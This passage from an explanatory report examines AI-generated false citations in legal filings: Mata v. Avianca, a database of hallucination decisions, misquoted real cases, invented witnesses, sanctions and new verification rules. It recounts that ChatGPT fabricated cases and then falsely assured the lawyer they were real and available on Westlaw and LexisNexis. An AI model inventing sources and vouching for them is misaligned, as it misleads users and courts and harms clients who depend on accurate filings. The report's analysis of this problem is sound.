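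A brief can also harm the client even if all its citations are sound. Hicks describes research by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. In a deposit dispute like *Mitchell*, a landlord's brief could cite only real and current cases but concede that the 30 days began when the tenant moved out. Checking the citations would not reveal this problem, and the landlord might have to pay double.

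Recording each check separately, instead of giving the citation a single green mark, can reduce this risk. For *Blackwell v. Eskin*, the record would show that the case exists and the name matches, but the space for "read and supports the point" would still be empty. A lawyer could then see which decisions nobody had read. The decisions that the main argument depends on need to be read even if the software found nothing wrong.

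## Wrong citations in court: numbers, sanctions and duties

If nobody catches a false citation before filing, the opponent and the judge have to deal with it. Courts have mostly relied on rules older than ChatGPT that make whoever signs a document responsible for its contents. By late November 2026, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed 2,334 decisions about AI-generated errors (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). New decisions seem to have become less frequent during 2026, but it is unclear how much of the apparent decline is due to sanctions, better models or gaps in the data.

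### How invented cases reached a federal court

Judge Castel set out the events of *Mata v. Avianca* in his sanctions opinion of June 2023. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers needed authority for the argument that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the time limit.

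Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had always practiced in state courts. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of "super search engine". He first told it to argue that the bankruptcy paused the time limit. ChatGPT replied that it did, but cited no cases. Schwartz then asked for supporting case law, for specific holdings and for more cases, and ChatGPT generated them. In the prompts quoted in the opinion, he never asked whether the argument was right or whether any court had rejected it.

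The false cases then went through several stages at which someone could have stopped them:

- **March 1, 2023:** Peter LoDuca, a colleague, signed and filed the document because Schwartz was not admitted to that court. LoDuca read it for style and opened none of the cases.
- **March 15:** Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven. Mata's lawyers withdrew nothing.
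- **April 11 and 12:** After searching for the cases himself, the judge ordered LoDuca to supply copies of nine decisions.
- **April 25:** LoDuca swore to an affidavit, written by Schwartz, that attached copies or excerpts of all but one. Six of them were ChatGPT's inventions.
- **May 4:** The judge ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions.
- **May 25:** Schwartz admitted for the first time that the cases came from ChatGPT and were false.

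The longest invented decision was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. Its citation was 925 F.3d 1339, but that page is part of a real decision, *J.D. v. Azar*. The text begins as a claim over George Varghese's death and turns into Anish Varghese's complaint about an overbooked flight. It also cites other cases that do not exist. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish", so reading the first pages would have been enough to raise doubts. Another invented decision, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as precedent.

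Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and whether the others were fake. It replied that the cases were real and that Westlaw and LexisNexis had them. These replies did not verify the cases, because ChatGPT had generated the cases too. A better test was to look up the citations on free websites that display a decision when given its citation. Schwartz testified that he knew of such sites, and that he had looked for *Varghese* and failed to find it.

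He gave two accounts of when he asked. His May 25 affidavit suggested that the replies had misled him before he submitted the cases to the court. In a June 6 declaration, he said he asked after the May 4 order, when he already suspected that *Varghese* was false, and that the reply confirmed his suspicion.

### What the judge punished

Castel wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool. He also wrote that the record would look quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem soon after Avianca's brief or his April orders.

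Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires anyone who signs a filing to make a reasonable inquiry into the law first. When an opponent asks for sanctions under the rule, the signer has 21 days to withdraw the filing. After that, the court can impose sanctions for unreasonable conduct, even without bad faith. Judge Castel raised the matter without such a request, and in that situation the appeals court above him requires bad faith. He noted that poor and sloppy research alone would not have met that standard.

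The judge found bad faith separately for each lawyer. LoDuca had signed the March filing without any inquiry, sworn to an affidavit he knew nothing about, and obtained extra time by falsely claiming to be on vacation. Schwartz had strong reason to believe that two of the cases did not exist, but he avoided confirming it and kept silent in the April affidavit. The judge also held against Schwartz his conflicting accounts and his claim that ChatGPT had only supplemented his research, when it was practically all the research he did.

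The two lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 between them and send the opinion to Mata and to every judge named as an author of the false cases. The firm disputed the finding of bad faith and called the episode a good-faith mistake about an unfamiliar technology, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. That explanation is believable for March 1 but not for April 25, because by then Schwartz had read Avianca's brief and understood that the judge could not find the cases either.

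Castel attached the text of *Varghese* to his opinion as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis then both loaded the false text into their databases, with links from its citations. Within days they had replaced it with an image without links that readers could view but not search.

### What the database counts

Charlotin started the list *AI Hallucination Cases* in April 2025 because he could find little data on the problem. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on material invented by AI, usually false citations. An opponent's accusation alone is not enough, although he makes an exception for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. An entry may record only a warning, so the total is not a count of sanctions.

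The totals in the next table come from Willison's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), Charlotin's own page, Demir, and Robert. The last column shows the average daily increase since the row above.

| Date | Decisions listed | Added per day |
|---|---|---|
| May 25, 2025 | 116 | |
| December 29, 2025 | 712 | 2.7 |
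| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 |
| October 19, 2026 | 2,203 | 4.8 |
| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 | 3.7 |

Most of the American entries involve pro se litigants, people without a lawyer. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list on October 12 and found 1,492 entries from the United States. Of these, 885 (59%) involved pro se litigants and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

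The British barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list for the UK, which reached 100 entries in October. By his provisional count, 64% of the entries involve people representing themselves and 18% involve lawyers or law firms, with the rest mixed or unclear. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) includes suspected and disputed incidents, so an entry does not prove that anyone used AI.

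As of October 19, according to Demir, 933 of the 2,203 matters (42%) included a real authority cited for something it does not support. Some of these also included fabricated authorities, since one filing can contain both. Charlotin's entry for *Mata*, for example, records ten fabricated authorities and seven misrepresented ones. Not all of the other 58% are pure fabrications. The true share of misrepresentation is probably higher than 42%, because a misrepresented case is harder to catch than an invented one.

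### Why the totals are not an error rate

Calculating an error rate requires the number of filings written with AI, which nobody has. A false citation enters the database only if someone notices it, a court writes about it and Charlotin finds the decision. Suppose that people file 100,000 documents written with AI and that 2% contain a false citation. If opponents or judges notice a tenth of those, courts mention half of the noticed ones in decisions, and Charlotin finds 80% of those decisions, the database gains 80 entries. If opponents and judges notice twice as many, it gains 160, even though the share of filings with a false citation is still 2%.

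Opposing lawyers now have more reason to check for false citations. Bloomberg Government reported that the largest payments result from lawyers' requests to recover the cost of responding to such citations. In one Illinois case, a firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that found the false citations. Judges have also become more alert, and people now send Charlotin cases they come across.

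The count also depends on who compiles it. In early June 2026, Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases, while UNC Law Library found 889 cases with warnings about false citations on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw. The three counts were fairly close for federal courts, at about 720, 673 and 645 respectively, but were about 340, 216 and 152 for state courts. Errors in state courts are therefore easier to miss, and some may be on none of the three lists.

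For the same reasons, the split between lawyers and pro se litigants doesn't show which group makes more mistakes. The split also depends on how many documents each group files with AI and how closely opponents read them. Lee gives the same warning about his own percentages.

The recent decline may partly reflect delays in adding decisions to the database. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. These total 1,390, which leaves 944 from earlier years. But the database held only 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, so about 230 of the older ones were added later. If decisions from this summer and fall are also still being added, the counts for the latest quarters will rise.

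The number of entries added per day, which doesn't depend on the date of the decision, has also fallen. But it is affected by how much time Charlotin spends on the list, and he told Bloomberg Government in December 2025 that the work was "starting to feel a bit too much". The decline is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Charlotin concludes that there are not that many cases, all things considered. UNC Law Library is more pessimistic about similar data, because the lists include only people who were caught. Checking every citation in a random sample of filings would show which view is closer to the truth.

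### Real cases, false quotations

The typical failure in 2023 was citing an invented case, but the brief in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) cited only real ones. Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer, was appealing the longer sentence his client had received for leading others in drug trafficking. The judges first became suspicious because the brief's file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results", and CoCounsel is Thomson Reuters' AI assistant.

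They then found three quotations in the brief that appear nowhere in the sources cited for them. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed a similar increase in *United States v. Washington*, but the court had upheld it. The brief quoted *United States v. Anthony* as saying there was no evidence that the defendant had directed anyone, although that defendant had admitted doing so. The court had struck down the increase in that case because of a dispute over how to count participants.

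Howe had a staff member upload the trial documents and then spent six hours adding to the draft. He told the court that he was unfamiliar with the software and had not verified its output properly. The judges said that lawyers need to know how a tool can go wrong, even when a trusted company sells it. They refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from it and referred him for possible discipline. His client had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

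Other lawyers have trusted research products in the same way. Demir describes an October 2026 order in *Mercante v. Tarzia*, a federal case in New York, in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them. The lawyer in *Gauthier v. Goodyear* said he had tried to check his draft with an AI feature, which missed the problems. Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that chatbots are still the usual source of such errors. Vaquill AI's count is consistent with this, but only 117 of its 587 entries for American lawyers name a tool.

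In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), two Tennessee lawyers submitted invented cases and quotations. Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit sanctions attorneys for fake citations* (2026) reports more than 24 false citations. In one example from LawNext, the briefs attributed a sentence about frivolous claims to a decision that is about how to set lawyers' fees and does not discuss frivolous claims.

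### Invented witnesses, and errors on both sides

A brief can also misstate the facts. In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court fined Stephen Aarons $5,000 and held him in contempt over his brief in a murder appeal. He had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other material from the trial and expected "a bulletproof summary". The brief contained testimony from witnesses who did not exist, apparently including a description of the shooter's clothes.

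The error was in the brief's account of the trial, so it could be found only by comparing the brief with the transcript, not by checking citations. The court said Aarons showed no remorse or concern for his client, who is serving a life sentence. Aarons told Reuters he was remorseful and had made an honest mistake, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. A public defender has taken over the appeal, which was still pending in September.

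Courts generally count on opposing lawyers to expose false citations, as Avianca's lawyers did in *Mata*. A Mississippi case from June 2026 shows the weakness of relying on them. Both sides had used AI and cited false cases, and the judge removed lawyers from the case (Amir, 2026, *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*). Lawyers who don't read the cases they cite are unlikely to read their opponents' cases either, which leaves only the judge to notice the errors.

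Judges make the same mistake. The chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee criticized two of them in 2025 for publishing faulty rulings, and Demir notes that Charlotin's database includes judges' orders. An error in a ruling can do more damage than one in a brief because the ruling takes effect as soon as the judge issues it, before an opponent can check it, and the losing side may have to appeal.

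People can also rely on AI without meaning to. In November 2026 The Guardian reported that a senior English prosecutor had cited a nonexistent case, apparently taken from an AI answer shown during an internet search. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the report, which says two High Court judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

### Duties that already apply

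Rule 11 already makes American lawyers responsible for these errors. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe existing law supports the argument or that there is a serious case for changing it. The duty lasts as long as the lawyer keeps arguing the point. A firm normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations.

New York's professional rules, which resemble those of other states, impose a duty of candor: lawyers must not knowingly make a false statement of law to a court, and must correct an important one made earlier. They must also supervise their staff, which Howe failed to do when he left a staff member to oversee the AI draft. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina treated it as a simple matter that lawyers are responsible for the authorities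 they present, however those got into the brief.

England's High Court took a similar position in June 2025 in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, decided together with a second case. In *Ayinde*, a barrister's written argument for a homeless man cited five cases that did not exist. In the second case, 18 of 45 authorities did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on his own client's research. The judges ruled that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, and that the same duty applies when they rely on someone else's research. They listed possible sanctions, from public criticism and costs orders to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. They referred the lawyers to their regulators but did not start contempt proceedings. They also told heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners of law firms to take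 practical steps, because published guidance alone had not worked.

### New rules on verification

Some American states are going further by writing the duty to verify citations into their rules. The table shows where they stood as of October 2026, the latest date Demir reports. The Florida entry comes from UNC Law Library.

| Place | What the rule requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California courts | Courts must adopt policies on generative AI that address invented output | In force since September 2025 |
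| California lawyers | Lawyers must verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate | Proposed by the State Bar. Public comment closed on August 6, 2026 |
| Texas | Signers represent that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | Preliminary approval by the state Supreme Court on June 26, 2026 |
| Florida | Filings must verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited" | Adopted by the state Supreme Court in late May 2026 |

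California's rule for courts covers how judges and court staff use AI, so it would not have applied to a lawyer like Schwartz. The Texas proposal is the only one of the four that mentions quotations and holdings, the two things that were wrong in *Farris*. Lawyers could argue over whether a reversed holding is "accurately cited" under the Florida rule. None of the four would clearly have covered Aarons's invented witnesses.

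The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi decided against a special rule on generative AI, as Chief Judge Elrod (2026) explains in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*. The proposed rule would have required lawyers and people representing themselves to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a person had checked its text for accuracy. In many of the 13 public comments, people called this unnecessary because existing rules already require accurate filings, and the court agreed.

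### Do sanctions deter?

The penalties vary widely, and courts pay close attention to how lawyers respond once someone has raised the problem. The table compares five decisions. Three rows rely on Vaquill AI's summaries of the orders.

| Decision | The lawyers' response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *People v. Crabill* (Colorado, 2023) | Knew before the hearing, did not tell the court and blamed an intern | Suspension of a year and a day, with 90 days served |
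| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (Oregon, 2025 and 2026) | Deleted the false cases but kept the statements of law they had supported | $110,204, the largest sum for an American lawyer in the database |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* (Fifth Circuit, 2026) | Blamed "publicly available versions" of the cases | $2,500 |
| *United States v. Farris* (Sixth Circuit, 2026) | Admitted using AI and accepted responsibility | No fine, but no pay, removal from the case and a disciplinary referral |
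| *Lnu v. Blanche* (Ninth Circuit, 2026) | Filed a correction that did not disclose the use of AI | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court |

In *Fletcher*, Heather Hersh's reply brief contained 16 invented quotations and five other serious errors. When the judges asked how this had happened, she named several legal databases. The judges checked the case summaries in the databases that publish them and found none of the false quotations. They penalized her even though her side had won the appeal, and wrote that they would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming.

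There is some evidence that sanctions work. New decisions about wrong citations seem to have declined in 2026, after courts began ordering larger payments. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, told Bloomberg Government that higher fines would "hopefully" make firms take notice. Payments to the other side also reward the people best placed to find errors, which makes errors more likely to be caught.

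The evidence against a deterrent effect is at least as strong. Willison hoped in 2023 that the publicity around *Mata* would deter other lawyers, but later called that assumption naive. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that false citations continued despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. The number of database entries involving lawyers rose every year through 2026. Charlotin attributes the recent decline mainly to better AI models and tools, not to fear of punishment.

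None of this settles the question. AI use grew over the same years, so the number of cases could rise even if each lawyer became more careful. Better models could also reduce the number without any change in lawyers' behavior, although the ChatGPT drafting test described earlier showed no steady improvement after mid-2024.

Financial penalties alone are a weak incentive to check citations. Only 158 of the 587 entries for American lawyers show a payment of more than a dollar, and the median of those payments is $3,000. If courts caught one false filing in ten and fined the lawyer $3,000, the average fine per false filing would be $300. Checking 20 citations at ten minutes each takes more than three hours, and many lawyers would value that time at more than $300. The risk of losing a client, being suspended or having a page of search results about the mistake is a much stronger reason to check.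 Of the 587 entries, 116 record a professional sanction.

Penalties also work poorly on people who don't know about the risk. Schwartz, Howe and Aarons all claimed some ignorance of how their software could fail. By August 2026 that claim was hard to accept, and one New Mexico justice asked Aarons whether he watched the news. A larger fine might have done no more than three years of headlines to make him aware of the risk.

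### Does it help to disclose AI use?

With disclosure, judges and opponents would know which filings to read most closely. Disclosure also makes signers stop and think, and a false certificate is easier to prove than careless research. In *Lnu*, the Ninth Circuit required certificates from the sanctioned firm for two years, which puts the burden on lawyers who have already made the mistake.

But a statement that a lawyer used AI doesn't show whether the citations are right. If nearly everyone uses it, nearly every filing will include the same statement and judges will learn little from it. Some people will make a false disclosure in good faith, which could happen if they copied a case from the AI answer above a list of search results. Others will be evasive, as Hersh was when he did not mention AI until the judges asked directly.

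A duty to verify avoids most of these problems because it applies to every citation, whatever its source. Critics can still object that it repeats Rule 11. Its main benefit may be clarity, since "I confirmed that these cases exist" is much harder to misunderstand than "reasonable inquiry". No court seems to have measured whether either kind of rule reduces errors. Researchers could now compare Florida filings from before and after the state adopted its rule with filings from a state that has no such rule.

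### People without a lawyer

Rule 11 also binds people who represent themselves (pro se litigants), and courts have penalized them since the earliest cases of invented citations. In June 2023, eight days before the sanctions in *Mata*, a court in Maine dismissed a pro se litigant's complaint over invented cases and ordered the litigant to pay the other side's fees and costs. A federal court in Mississippi made another pro se litigant pay what Amazon had spent responding to false citations. Other courts have been more lenient. In May 2023, an Australian appeals court found fictitious authorities in a self-represented man's case and dismissed his appeal, but imposed no penalty.

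The argument for treating lawyers and litigants without lawyers alike is that the opponent spends the same money searching for a nonexistent case whoever cited it. Judges also lose time, which delays other people's cases, including those of other litigants without lawyers. A judge in Laredo, Texas, wrote in 2025 that one of the country's busiest courts had few resources to spare for finding AI errors.

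The argument for leniency is that the rule requires an inquiry that is reasonable "under the circumstances", and people without a lawyer are in different circumstances from lawyers. A lawyer has training, a license and usually a research service, while a tenant facing eviction may have a phone and a week to respond. Many people in that position have never learned that a case can be invented, or that a real one can be overruled. A fine that is minor for a law firm could also cost them a month's rent.

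For some people without lawyers, a chatbot may be the only help available. Charlotin told Bloomberg Government that AI has improved access to justice, even though many of the false citations come from people without lawyers. The blog post that quoted The Guardian instead likens the technology to a scam, because it persuades people that they are ready for a courtroom when they are not. The database can't be used to determine which view is right, since it lists people whom AI harmed but leaves out those who used it to meet a deadline, understand a letter or find a good defense. The test of civil legal problems described earlier suggests that the benefit is real but uneven, because models explained the law far better than they directed people to local help.

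Courts could protect opponents without shutting these litigants out. A judge could begin with a warning, tell the litigant to supply a copy of each cited decision, and link to a free lookup page. The judge would then reserve fines and costs for people who ignored the warning or lied about it. This would take some of the court's time, but less than a sanctions hearing.

It would also keep a bad citation from defeating a good argument. Suppose the New Jersey tenant cites an invented case for the rule that a landlord must try to re-let an empty apartment. The rule is real, and *Sommer v. Kridel* supports it. If the judge threw out the whole filing, the tenant would be worse off than the law requires. A judge who struck out only the citation and looked up the rule could still reach the right result.
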